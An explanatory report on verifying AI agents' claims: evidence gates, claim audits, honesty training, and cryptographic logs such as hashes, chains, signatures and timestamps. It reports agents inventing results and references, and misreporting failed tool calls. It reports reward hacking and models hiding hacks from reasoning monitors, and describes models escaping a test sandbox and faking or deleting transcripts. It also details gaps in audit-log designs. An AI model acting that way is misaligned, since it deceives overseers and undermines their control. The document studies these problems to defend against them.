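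Wang and colleagues applied the same audit to 344 links from three other research systems. Of these, 14 (4%) had drifted and 172 (50%) were unverifiable. Of XCIENTIST's 362 links, 3 (1%) had drifted and 26 (7%) were unverifiable. Most of XCIENTIST's advantage therefore lies in its record-keeping, which its designers built it for. The systems also made different claims, so the audit doesn't show which one does better research.

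The paper's headline measure, the "claim drift rate", combines drifted and unverifiable claims. The system InternAgent-1.5 has a rate of 100% on one set of 16 claims about which method ran, because all 16 were unverifiable. The audit had not shown any of them to be wrong, so the rate alone could be misread as a complete failure by the system to describe its own work. The researchers publish the separate counts and advise readers to consult them.

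### When an agent writes "verified" itself

An agent can label a result "verified" without having checked it. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined ten announcements of code fixes on AITRAP, a platform where many agents solve problems together. In each announcement, the platform's coordinating agent, which one of the researchers operates, declared that a fix had passed. In four cases, the fix was not in the location given in the announcement.

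Two of these four fixes were in a different file, and a third was in a folder outside the search. In the fourth case, the expected code was in the named file after all. Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own "failed" verdict because they had not written down the exact check behind it. Ten claims from one platform are too few to estimate how often agents do this, but the fourth case shows that a "failed" verdict needs a documented check as much as a "passed" one.

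Letting only a separate system issue the label answers this objection. On Hugging Face, writing "verified" in the notes for a score doesn't produce the badge, which requires a valid token. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's individual statements. The software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model cannot access. The model marks where each claim comes from, and a separate program compares the claims with the receipts before assigning the final label. If an email search returned three messages and the agent reports five, the program detects the mismatch.

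In tests, this method caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. The tests used correct responses with errors inserted on purpose, so the rates may differ for mistakes that agents make on their own. Basu also argues that "verified" and "unverified" are too coarse for some statements. For example, an agent might write that "Alice seems stressed about the project", which no tool output contains but her emails may support. The program labels the statement as an inference and checks only that the emails exist. Other systems block claims that have no evidence.

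### When readers take "unverified" for "false"

Readers who treat "unverified" as "false" will reject many true claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that traces numbers in agents' papers to the files they came from. In two samples of numbers the checker had failed to certify, human annotators could trace 57% and 72%. When Wang and colleagues searched more widely for evidence on all 198 unverifiable links in their audit, they found support for 135, confirmed drift in 35 and left 28 unresolved. The 35 confirmed cases are still a reason not to rely on unverified claims.

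Experiments with news readers suggest the misunderstanding is a real risk. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings of them by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, with similar effects on true and false headlines. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labelling images as AI-generated reduced belief in the true claims they illustrated. These labels concerned only the origin of the material, yet readers seem to have treated them as warnings about its accuracy. "Self-reported" may have the same effect, although neither study tested that label or "unverified".

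Leaving some claims unlabelled can also mislead readers. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes earlier research in which marking only some headlines as false made the unmarked ones seem more accurate, and marking true headlines as "verified" countered the effect. This suggests that every claim in a report should have a label, with separate labels for claims that failed a check and claims that nobody has finished checking.

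It also helps to say why a claim is unverified. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks claims in scientific papers for human reviewers, lists the missing materials beside each unverified claim. "Not yet checked: the results file for seed 4 is missing" is harder to mistake for an accusation than "unverified", and it shows the author what to supply.

### When a label gets lost

Labels often disappear when people copy or summarise claims. Hugging Face includes a verification field in its leaderboard data, but the sample code in its guide prints only each model's rank, name and score. A programmer who pastes that output into a report unintentionally removes the distinction between verified and unverified results.

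Keeping the label can be worse if the wording changes. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that is edited after approval, while its evidence and approval still refer to the old version. The paper calls this "silent epistemic promotion", because the new claim appears better supported than it is. For example, an editor might shorten "B reaches 91.4%, mean of five seeds, 2.1 points above A" to "B is the better classifier" and leave the verified mark in place. The records behind the mark would all be authentic, but nobody would have checked the new sentence.

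Tiltack and colleagues propose that approval should apply to one exact version and lapse after any change in meaning. They have tested the rules on formal models and constructed cases, but not yet in real publishing. A simpler measure is to attach a link to the full record, which gives details such as who ran the test and with what settings. The EvalEval Coalition does this for scores that it sends to Hugging Face. A person or a summarising program may leave out the link when repeating a score, so a reader who sees a score without one should treat it as unverified until they find its record.

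## How can an agent be made to attach evidence before it makes a claim?

A claim is easier to check if the agent recorded its evidence first. Developers can ask for this in the prompt, enforce it in the software around the agent, or reward it in training. A prompt instruction is easy to add, but the agent may ignore it. Software can block any claim that lacks evidence, although the agent may still attach poor evidence. Training could make the agent more inclined to support its claims, but it could also teach the agent to get the reward without doing the work.

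### Instructions in the prompt

Instructions alone have often failed to make agents report accurately. Despite explicit rules, many of Lee and colleagues' research agents reported numbers that contradicted their logs, and agents in *PRBench* invented data.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared research systems, including DeepScientist, an open-source research agent that they ran 15 times. Its instructions were to retrieve citations from scholarly databases, and it had the tools to do so, but the logs show that it never used them in any run. It wrote its references from memory, and 42 of the 201 did not match a real publication.

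All 15 runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer model might follow the instruction, but a developer would have to check the logs to find out. A program can check them automatically and block any paper that contains a reference the agent never retrieved.

### EviBound's two gates

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) presents a system with one gate before an experiment runs and another afterwards. EviBound treats every claim as unverified until it finds the required evidence in MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker that stores each run's settings, measurements and files under a unique identifier.

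For each task, the agents first write an evidence contract, a structured file that lists what must exist if the task succeeds. For one run of classifier B from the earlier invented example, the contract could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | The 32-character code under which MLflow stores the run |
| Metrics | Test accuracy, a number between 0 and 1 |
| Artifacts | The trained model, the results file and the training log |
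| Status | Finished |

The approval gate checks this contract before any code runs. The contract must include every field, give each metric a type and a permitted range, and name the files. Placeholders such as "TBD" are not allowed, so the system must create the run identifier in advance. Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. If they reject it, they get up to two attempts to correct it. The same three agents propose the code, so their approval is closer to a self-check than to an outside review.

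The code then runs in an isolated environment and logs its results to MLflow. Afterwards, the verification gate looks up the run identifier, confirms that the run finished and compares the stored files with the list in the contract. If the contract sets required metrics, the gate also checks that each one exists and is within its range. These checks don't rely on a model's judgment, and only tasks that pass them go into the report.

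When a task fails, EviBound sends it back to the step that seems to have caused the failure. If the run crashed, the agents repair the code. If files are missing, the agents log the evidence again. If a metric is out of range, they revise the contract, because the original criteria may have been too strict or badly specified.

Revising the contract after a bad result is risky. Suppose the agents required an accuracy of at least 0.9 and classifier B reached 0.85. They could lower the requirement to 0.8, and the same result would pass. A reader who saw only the final contract would not know the requirement had changed, so the report should also include the earlier version.

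### What the eight tasks show

Chen tested EviBound on eight short machine learning tasks and compared it with two simpler setups. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Setup | Tasks with false claims | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask the agent to reflect on and criticise its work | 8 of 8 (100%) | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 (25%) | 28 minutes |
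| Both gates | 0 of 8 (0%) | 26 minutes |

With both gates, seven tasks passed. The approval gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders.

The 100% figure depends on how Chen defines a false claim. A claim of success counts as false if MLflow doesn't contain the evidence for it, but logging to MLflow was optional in the prompt-only setup, so an agent that did the work and saved its files elsewhere would have failed. The result shows that the prompts did not get the agent to leave evidence where a program could find it, which doesn't mean the agent did none of the work.

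The 25% figure is harder to justify. In one of the two tasks, the agent promised eight metrics and logged only five. In the other, it used a placeholder as the run identifier and forgot to save its output files. The verification gate rejected both, so neither false claim would have reached the report. In these cases, the approval gate only prevented wasted runs. It may also have stopped useful work, because the task it blocked had passed with the verification gate alone.

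Chen ran each task only once per setup and argues that this is enough because MLflow always returns the same answer about the same run. However, the agent may behave differently if it repeats a task. Eight tasks designed by the system's sole author also can't show how well the system would work elsewhere. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed with the verification gate alone.

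A more basic limitation is that the gates mainly check whether a run finished and whether certain files exist. One task requires an image with a particular name. Another requires a file with entries for a result, a confidence level and a time, but accepts any content in those entries. None of the eight task specifications includes a check of the report's numbers against the logs.

Chen's introduction gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file contains 76.2%. The verification procedure could miss this mismatch because no step compares the file with the report's text. The 76.2% in the file would pass if the contract permits any accuracy between 0 and 1.

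False content in the file itself could also pass. The invented files in *PRBench*, for example, would satisfy a gate that checks only whether files exist. Chen points out that an agent can't fake a run identifier without logging something to MLflow, but the agent's own code determines what it logs, so the record of a result is no more independent than that code, even though MLflow is separate software.

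EviBound also examines one run at a time. For classifier B, it could confirm that each of the five runs finished and left a results file. It would not check that their mean is 91.4%, because comparisons across runs are outside its scope.

### Evidence for each sentence

ScientistOne, a research system that Google introduced in May 2026 and now calls the Science One Framework, applies the requirement to individual claims in a paper. It reads the literature on a problem, develops and tests solutions, and writes up the best one. Meng and colleagues designed it around a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires a recorded chain from every claim to a source. The standard covers four types of claim, and a program called the Claim Verifier checks them before the system releases a paper.

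| Type of claim | Evidence the standard requires | What the Claim Verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Citation: "Smith et al. showed X" | The cited work exists, and its content fits the description | The work is in the bibliography, and a language model judges whether its abstract supports the claim |
| Numerical: "B reaches 91.4%" | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | The number is close enough to the one in the cited record |
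| Methodological: "we use a 3-layer network" | The code that implements the method | The description overlaps with the cited part of the experiment log |
| Conclusion: "B outperforms A" | Supporting claims, and reasoning that a checker can follow | No specific rule |

The system assembles the evidence before it writes any prose for the paper. A language model receives the literature summary, experiment log, scores and code, and drafts an outline of the argument. Each factual claim in the outline has a tag identifying its evidence. For example, the claim that B reaches 91.4% might be tagged with line 212 of the experiment log.

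The outline then goes through a loop of three steps, Ground, Critic and Resolve. In the Ground step, ordinary programs check that the tagged evidence exists and that the main score matches the best run. They also check whether scores for competing methods come from the literature summary, and label them as estimates if they don't. Each claim is labeled supported, partly supported or unsupported.

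In the Critic step, a language model looks for problems that these programs can't detect, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons. In the Resolve step, a model rewrites the outline to fix the problems from both checks, and drops or softens unsupported claims. The loop runs at most twice and stops earlier if no problems remain. If too few claims have support at the end, the system abandons the paper.

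A model writes the paper only after this, one section at a time, using the outline and the verified numbers. Writing can still introduce errors, such as a paraphrase that goes further than the original claim or a citation placed beside the wrong statement. The Claim Verifier therefore runs again on the finished draft, and a model rewrites or removes the sentences that fail. The system releases the paper only when no serious violations remain.

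Google's two accounts differ slightly on what happens to overstated claims. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, write that the system restates them more cautiously instead of removing them, while the paper allows both. Restating a claim lets readers see and judge it, whereas they can't tell when one has been removed.

### How strong are ScientistOne's links?

Across 15 papers, the Claim Verifier found matching evidence for 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%). Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures by hand and found at most four real mismatches. The others were the program's mistakes, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

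The matching rule is loose, however. A number passes if it is within 5% of the recorded value, and the program also searches the three lines before and after the cited one. In the invented example, A scored 89.3% and B scored 91.4%, a relative difference of about 2.3%, so B's score would pass even if its tag pointed to A's result. To catch misattributed numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, a checker would also have to confirm which experiment the log line describes.

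The agent that develops the solution also maintains the experiment log, so a number can match the log and still be wrong. A separate evaluation program produces the scores, and Meng and Pfister describe a read-only record of its outputs. A number from this record has better support than one from the agent's log.

Claims about methods are harder to check. The standard requires a link to the code, but the rule in the table compares the description only with the experiment log. In one of the 15 papers, ScientistOne described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", although the code followed fixed rules and never called a language model. The Claim Verifier missed this error, and Google found it only in a later audit of the finished papers. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" can also pass the check, because no recorded number contradicts it.

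Before releasing a paper, ScientistOne strips out all the evidence tags, so readers see "91.4%" without a source. To trace the number, they would need the system's working files and would have to search them for it, and it might appear in several places. They also couldn't tell whether a claim passed a numerical comparison or depended on a language model's opinion of an abstract.

The tags would clutter the text, but Google could supply them in a separate file or as links. Readers could then repeat the checks, and the tags would help anyone who later revised the paper. Without them, it is hard to tell a carefully checked paper from one produced by a system that checked nothing.

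### Storing every tool result

A tag on the final number may not help if the agent invented one of the inputs. DREAMS, a University of Michigan system that runs simulations of materials, had this problem among others. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists five recurring failures in an early version:

- The agent made up a final result.
- The agent made up a value for a later step to use.
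- The agent calculated a number itself instead of using a tool.
- The agent reported success after a tool had reported failure.
- The agent reused an earlier result that was no longer valid.

The developers extended the evidence requirement to every tool call. Before a tool runs, the agent must state which part of the study the call belongs to and why it chose each setting, and the tool rejects any call that leaves these out. Because the agent writes its reasons before it sees the result, it can't adapt them to fit that result. The stated reasons may still differ from whatever led the model to choose the settings.

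DREAMS stores each result in a record with the settings, the reasons and a unique reference. The record also contains references to any earlier results used, so a reviewer can trace the final number back to the first inputs. Only a tool call can create a record, and every number in the report must carry a reference to one, so an invented number has no reference of its own. When the agent does arithmetic on values from a raw output file, it must use a tool that compares those values with an excerpt from the file.

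Users can mark a setting as sensitive if it strongly affects the answer. For each sensitive setting, the agent must cite the earlier result that produced its value. A program checks that the cited result exists and that the two values are equal.

Equal values don't prove that the source is appropriate. An agent could justify one setting by citing a test of a different setting that happened to produce the same number. A language model therefore judges whether each source makes sense. The developers tested five models in this role on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes. Each model judged each case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the results for three of the models.

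| Model used as judge | Fakes approved (of 83) | Legitimate cases flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

The best judge depends on which mistake does more harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through the fewest fakes, but researchers would have had to recheck ten sound results. The developers used these cases to refine the judge's rules, so it may do worse on new kinds of fakes. In one run, the judge accounted for about 10% of the text the models processed. The developers were still working on these safeguards when they described them, and the published DREAMS paper doesn't include them.

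### Rewards in training

Software gates can block unsupported claims, but they don't make the model less likely to produce them. Training might, if it rewarded the model for supporting its claims. But the model learns from what the grader detects, so if EviBound's verification gate supplied the reward, the model could learn to create files with the right names instead of supporting its claims.

This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is graded. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other models had rates above 10%. Gray Swan warns that even a low rate leads to frequent dishonesty, because agents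 have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from success. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues ask the model to add a "confession" after its main answer, saying whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

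The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest.

A confession is still self-reported and does not supply the missing evidence. It can show a reviewer where to look, but only if the model recognises the problem. The research agent with the faulty completion check, for example, might not have known that anything was wrong.

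Penalising admissions can have the opposite effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Reviewers can read this text for signs of cheating. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

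*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

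The experiment studied written reasoning, and the effect on final reports may differ. Still, penalising agents for admitting that evidence is missing could make them admit it less often without reducing the number of gaps. Scoring disclosed gaps higher than hidden ones would reduce this risk, provided the grader can find the hidden ones.

Another option is to keep the evidence check out of training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or using their outputs as a training signal. A developer could likewise use an evidence check to decide which claims reach the report, but not to reward the model. The model would then have less opportunity to learn the check's weaknesses during training, although an agent that gets several attempts at passing it could still discover them during a run.

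## What does a hash prove, and what does it leave unproved?

Someone may overwrite an agent's stored results file by accident or edit it on purpose, so a reader who opens it later needs to know whether it has changed. A hash lets the reader check this for one file. Other methods build on hashes: chains cover whole logs, signatures identify signers, and timestamps record dates. None of these methods, including hashing, shows that the number in the file is right.

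### How a hash works

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash. For example, the hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf. A reader who knows the original hash of a file can therefore check their own copy by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

The comparison is useful only if it is infeasible to find a different file with the same hash as the original, a property called second-preimage resistance. McPherrin (2019), in *Colliding the sum checksum*, recalls having to hand in checksums of a programming assignment on paper so that the grader could later confirm that the code had not changed after the deadline. The checksum had 16 bits and therefore only 65,536 possible values, so a student could have improved the program after the deadline and then kept making trivial changes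 until its checksum matched the one on paper.

Collision resistance is a stronger property, which makes it infeasible to find any two files with the same hash. A student who plans ahead could prepare an honest program and a better one before the deadline, then vary both until a version of each has the same hash. This is easier than matching a fixed checksum, which takes about 2^256 attempts for an ideal 256-bit hash, compared with about 2^128 to find a colliding pair. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would still need about 11 trillion years to find the pair. Agents' reports need collision resistance because an agent often writes the file it hashes, so it could prepare two versions.

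Some older functions no longer have this property. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, still widely identifies files and changes by their SHA-1 hashes, although SHA-1 collisions are now practical. Reis (2026) explains in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* that Git software can reduce the risk by detecting files constructed to collide. A SHA-256 hash of the code is still better evidence than a SHA-1 commit identifier.

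SHA-256 itself remains secure. It processes data in 64 steps, and researchers test weakened versions with fewer. In *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, Wain (2026) constructed inputs that produce any chosen hash in a 20-step version, using about 191 hours on a ten-core computer. Theoretical attacks work on up to 47 steps, but they need at least 2^240 evaluations.

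A hash can fail to match even when nobody has tampered with the evidence. Saving a table with different line endings, or writing 91.40 instead of 91.4, changes the hash but not the meaning. Systems that hash log entries therefore need a canonical form, a fixed rule for turning each entry into bytes. Otherwise two programs may hash the same event differently.

### Hash lists, chains and trees

The harness can cover a whole bundle of files with one hash by listing every file's name and hash, then hashing the list. If a file changes, the list shows which one. The reader has to trust whoever supplied the hash of the list, because anyone who can replace both the files and the list can make them match again.

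A log keeps growing, so it needs a structure that can take new entries. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

Here H is the hash function, r_i is the new record, and the two bars mean that one piece of data follows the other. The latest hash is called the head. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small software library that works this way. The first entry has no previous hash, so the library uses the word "GENESIS" instead. A verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

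Suppose the log for classifier B, from the earlier invented example, has three entries, and someone changes the second accuracy from 90.1% to 92.1%. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the edit | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed 1: 91.2% | 4c1e | Seed 1: 91.2% | 4c1e |
| 2 | Seed 2: 90.1% | a93f | Seed 2: 92.1% | 07d2 |
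| 3 | Seed 3: 91.8% | e05b | Seed 3: 91.8% | 6b88 |

If the editor changes only the record, the log still contains a93f for entry 2, while the verifier computes 07d2 and reports a mismatch. The third record is unchanged, but its hash changes too because it depends on the second.

The editor can make the chain consistent again by replacing a93f with 07d2 and e05b with 6b88. Recomputing the hashes takes almost no time, even for a long log. Someone who sees only the new chain can't tell that another one existed, but a reader who received the head e05b before the edit can, because the chain now ends in 6b88.

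A chain therefore shows that the entries and their order match a particular head. The reader has to trust whoever kept that head. If the agent keeps it on the same machine as the log, the chain protects against accidental damage and careless edits, but not against deliberate changes by the agent. The head could instead go to the reader by email, to another company's server or to a public ledger, as long as the agent can't change it there.

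Agents have tried to alter their records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and reached other organisations' systems. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated and found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. A head deposited elsewhere would have exposed later changes to any entries it covered, though it would not have stopped the escape.

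If the harness deposits a head once an hour, someone has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between agents and their tools and logs every call, and acknowledges that the design has this weakness. More frequent deposits shorten the gap but cost more.

To check one entry of a chain against its head, a reader needs the chain from that entry onwards. A Merkle tree lets a reader check one record with much less data. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With four records A, B, C and D, a reader who has C and the root needs only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B to check C. For a million records, 20 hashes are enough, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

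With a Merkle tree, the owner can prove that a record belongs to the batch behind a given root while keeping the other records private. As with a hash chain, the reader has to trust the source of the root. Mandato combines the two by chaining individual entries and periodically computing a Merkle root for a batch of them.

### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature on the head of a chain shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed that exact log. Someone who edited the log without the key could rebuild the hashes but could not sign the new head. The key holder could do both. If the agent can use the key, the signature adds little evidence beyond the agent's own claims, so the key should belong to a separate system, as in Basu's signed tool receipts.

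The reader has to trust that the key belongs to the named signer and that nobody has stolen it. Anyone can create a key and attach a laboratory's name to it, so the reader needs to get the matching public key from a source other than the report.

The signature method can also weaken over time. Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack significantly weakens HAWK but affects no system in use. An archive meant to last for decades should record which methods it uses and add new signatures and timestamps before the old ones become unsafe.

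A date written by the agent is only the agent's claim. To get an outside timestamp, the harness sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without needing to see the file. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines a common format for this. The timestamp shows that the hash existed no later than the stated time, but the reader has to trust the service's clock and key. Racioppi's design can also use qualified timestamps, which EU law presumes to be accurate.

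An outside timestamp does not show when the work began. If a service stamps B's results at 15:00 on 4 December, the agent may have produced them that morning or a month earlier. Similarly, a stamp on the recorded method does not show that the agent wrote the method down before seeing the results.

A reader can set an earliest date for a log entry by supplying a long random number for the harness to include in it. The training that the entry describes could still be older than the number. If the agent has to use the number as the training seed, the result depends on it too. An agent that follows this rule could not have produced the result before receiving the number, and rerunning the training with that seed can show whether the agent followed it.

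Some systems put hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, instead of using one timestamping service. The order of entries may differ from the order of events. Brömme notes in the black-box proposal that the order of entries can depend on fees, network delays and how the system groups transactions.

### Why short values need a secret number

A laboratory that wants to commit to a result now and reveal it later, for example when a paper is ready, can publish the result's hash. Nobody can calculate backwards from a hash to its input, a property that CryptoHack's *Hash Functions* calls preimage resistance. However, the hash doesn't keep the result secret if the input is easy to guess.

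An accuracy given to one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, from 0.0% to 100.0%. An outsider can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the published hash. Adding the classifier's name or the date to the hashed text doesn't keep the accuracy secret if the outsider knows or can guess them.

The solution is a keyed commitment:

`c = HMAC-SHA-256(k, m)`

HMAC is a standard method for hashing a message together with a key. The laboratory computes c = HMAC(k, m), where k is a secret random 256-bit number and m is the message, such as "classifier B, test accuracy 91.4%". It publishes c and keeps k and m private. An outsider who guesses the accuracy correctly still can't confirm it without k. Later the laboratory reveals k and m, and anyone can recompute c.

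The laboratory can't switch to 92.4% after publishing c, because it would need another key and message that also produce c. It should choose a new key for every result. If it reused one, equal results would have equal commitments, and revealing the key for one result would make all the others easy to guess.

The laboratory can also make more than one commitment. It could publish separate commitments to 1,001 different accuracies and later open only the convenient one, so the reader needs to know how many commitments the laboratory made.

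The same precaution applies to other short or predictable data. Mandato's log stores commitments to sensitive details of tool calls, so that an organisation can disclose the details later without keeping personal data in the log. A payment amount or a postcode would need a secret key to stay hidden. So would short or predictable records in a Merkle tree, because a reader checking one record also sees neighbouring hashes.

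### What remains open after every hash matches

None of these methods detects a number that was already false when the agent saved it. If the agent types 91.4% into a results file without training classifier B, the file can still have a valid hash, signature and timestamp.

Listing the hash of the training code next to the hash of the result shows which code and which result the report refers to, but not that the code produced the result. To establish that, somebody has to observe or repeat the run, or the agent has to run the code in a system that can attest to the run.

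Hashing also can't show that a record is complete or that it supports the sentence next to it. An attacker who controls the logger can suppress the real event and hash a harmless substitute, as Brömme points out in the black-box proposal.

An agent may have invented the hash in its report, since a model can easily write 64 plausible characters without running the hashing program. It may also have copied the hash of an earlier version of the file. A reader should therefore get the file and compute its hash with software the agent did not supply. A SHA-256 hash beginning with e3b0c442 almost certainly belongs to an empty file.

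The reader should also compare all 64 characters. Reports often shorten hashes to the first eight, but an ordinary computer can find another file with the same first eight in minutes, after about four billion attempts.

### Matching records to claims

Each mechanism supports only certain claims, so a report should specify which claim each one is used to support. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this, in which each evidence claim includes the event, the property claimed, the mechanism, the assumptions behind it, its limits and the threat it is meant to counter.

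A hash with an outside timestamp can show that B's seed 3 file was created by 4 December and has not changed since, so it would reveal any later edit. This assumes that the timestamping service is honest and that the file is still available. It doesn't show that B produced the number.

The table applies the model to several kinds of record for classifier B.

| Record | Claim it can support | What the reader has to trust | What it leaves open |
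|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The seed 3 file matches the hash published earlier | The source of the published hash | Whether the accuracy is right |
| Outside timestamp | The hash existed by 15:00 on 4 December | The timestamping service | When the run took place |
| Signature | Someone with the test server's key signed the file | That the key belongs to the server and remains secret | Whether the signed content is true |
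| Sequence numbers or links | The log places seed 2 before seed 3 | The system that orders the entries | Whether the runs happened in that order |
| Log entry | An event passed through the logger | That nobody can bypass or alter the logger | Whether other events went unlogged |
| Recorded approval | A named person approved the method | The person's identity and authority | Whether the person understood the method |
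| Auditing agent's finding | The auditing agent compared selected records with a rule | That it interpreted the rule correctly | Whether the finding is right |

In the evidence model, a signed finding from an auditing agent (the last row) is another claim, although it may look more authoritative than the log the agent examined. The auditor can make mistakes or receive manipulated records. The model's recommended safeguards are separate keys, a separate logging path and occasional checks by people.

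The model is a vocabulary that Brömme has not tested in a working system. Readers can still use it to notice when a report supports a claim from one row with evidence from another, such as a signature offered as proof that a reported accuracy is correct.

### AIVS, a format for evidence bundles

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, describes a concrete format, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard. Despite its name, it is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. It packs the record of one agent session into a compressed archive with five files:

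- a log with one row per action
- a file of general information, such as the session's name and the number of actions
- a signature file
- the signer's public key
- a program that checks the bundle

Each row has a SHA-256 hash that covers the previous row's hash. AIVS then joins all the row hashes and hashes the result to get one chain hash for the session. The optional signature applies to this chain hash. The recipient can check the bundle offline with only Python installed.

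An earlier version joined the fields of each row with colons before hashing them. Two different rows could then produce the same text. For example, the fields "a:b" and "c" become "a:b:c", and so do "a" and "b:c". The current version uses a canonical form that keeps the fields separate.

A more serious problem is that the row hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the cost and the time, but not the tool's inputs, outputs or error messages. Stone left these out so that software could shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore change an accuracy in a tool's output from 90.1% to 92.1% and every hash would still match, and the draft's sample verifier would print "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified."

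The same gap affects JavaScript that an agent runs. The draft recommends storing the source code and its hash in the input field, and describes this as cryptographic proof of what ran. But the chain doesn't cover that field, so someone editing the record could replace both the code and its hash. Ojewale and colleagues' library hashes the whole record. AIVS could keep its shortened outputs and still protect the originals by adding a hash of each full output to the fields that the row hash covers. Redacted inputs would need a keyed commitment instead, because someone could guess a password or other short value and check the guess against a plain hash.

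The draft's two verification procedures have another gap. One recomputes the row hashes and the other checks the signature on the stored chain hash, but neither recalculates the chain hash from the rows and compares it with the signed one. A program that followed the draft literally would accept a rebuilt or shortened log with the old signature. A careful developer would add the comparison, but recipients can't assume that every verifier has it.

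Running the enclosed program also means trusting the sender, who could supply one that always prints "VERIFIED". The draft offers a separately distributed verifier, mainly for organisations that forbid running enclosed scripts. That verifier would also be the better choice for any recipient who doubts the sender.

AIVS can include a Merkle tree for a set of web pages. If the number of pages is odd, it pairs the last one with itself. The three pages A, B and C therefore have the same root hash as the four pages A, B, C and C, so the root hash alone doesn't prove how many pages there were.

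Stone's draft acknowledges that the timestamps come from the sender's own clock, that only the sender vouches for the public key, and that an agent that controls its log can invent a whole session with a valid chain. It recommends running the logger separately from the agent and adding outside timestamps. These warnings contradict the draft's opening statement that anyone can verify that every action is "accounted for and unmodified".

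### What attested hardware adds

Hashes alone can't connect a result to the program that produced it, but a trusted execution environment can help. This is a hardware-protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program loads, the processor hashes it and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote reader can then compare the reported hash with the expected program's hash, a process called remote attestation.

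The signed report can also cover a result if the program passes the hash of its output to the processor for inclusion. A test program for classifier B could load the model and the test set, calculate the accuracy and attest to the result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method to produce attested records of models' performance, fairness and safety much more efficiently than mathematical proofs do.

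The protection has to extend to the graphics processor (GPU), where most AI computation happens. Intel's older SGX system can't do this by itself, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026). Newer systems combine protected main processors with protected Nvidia GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that these systems encrypt the connections between the chips, and the reader checks reports from both the main processor and the GPU.

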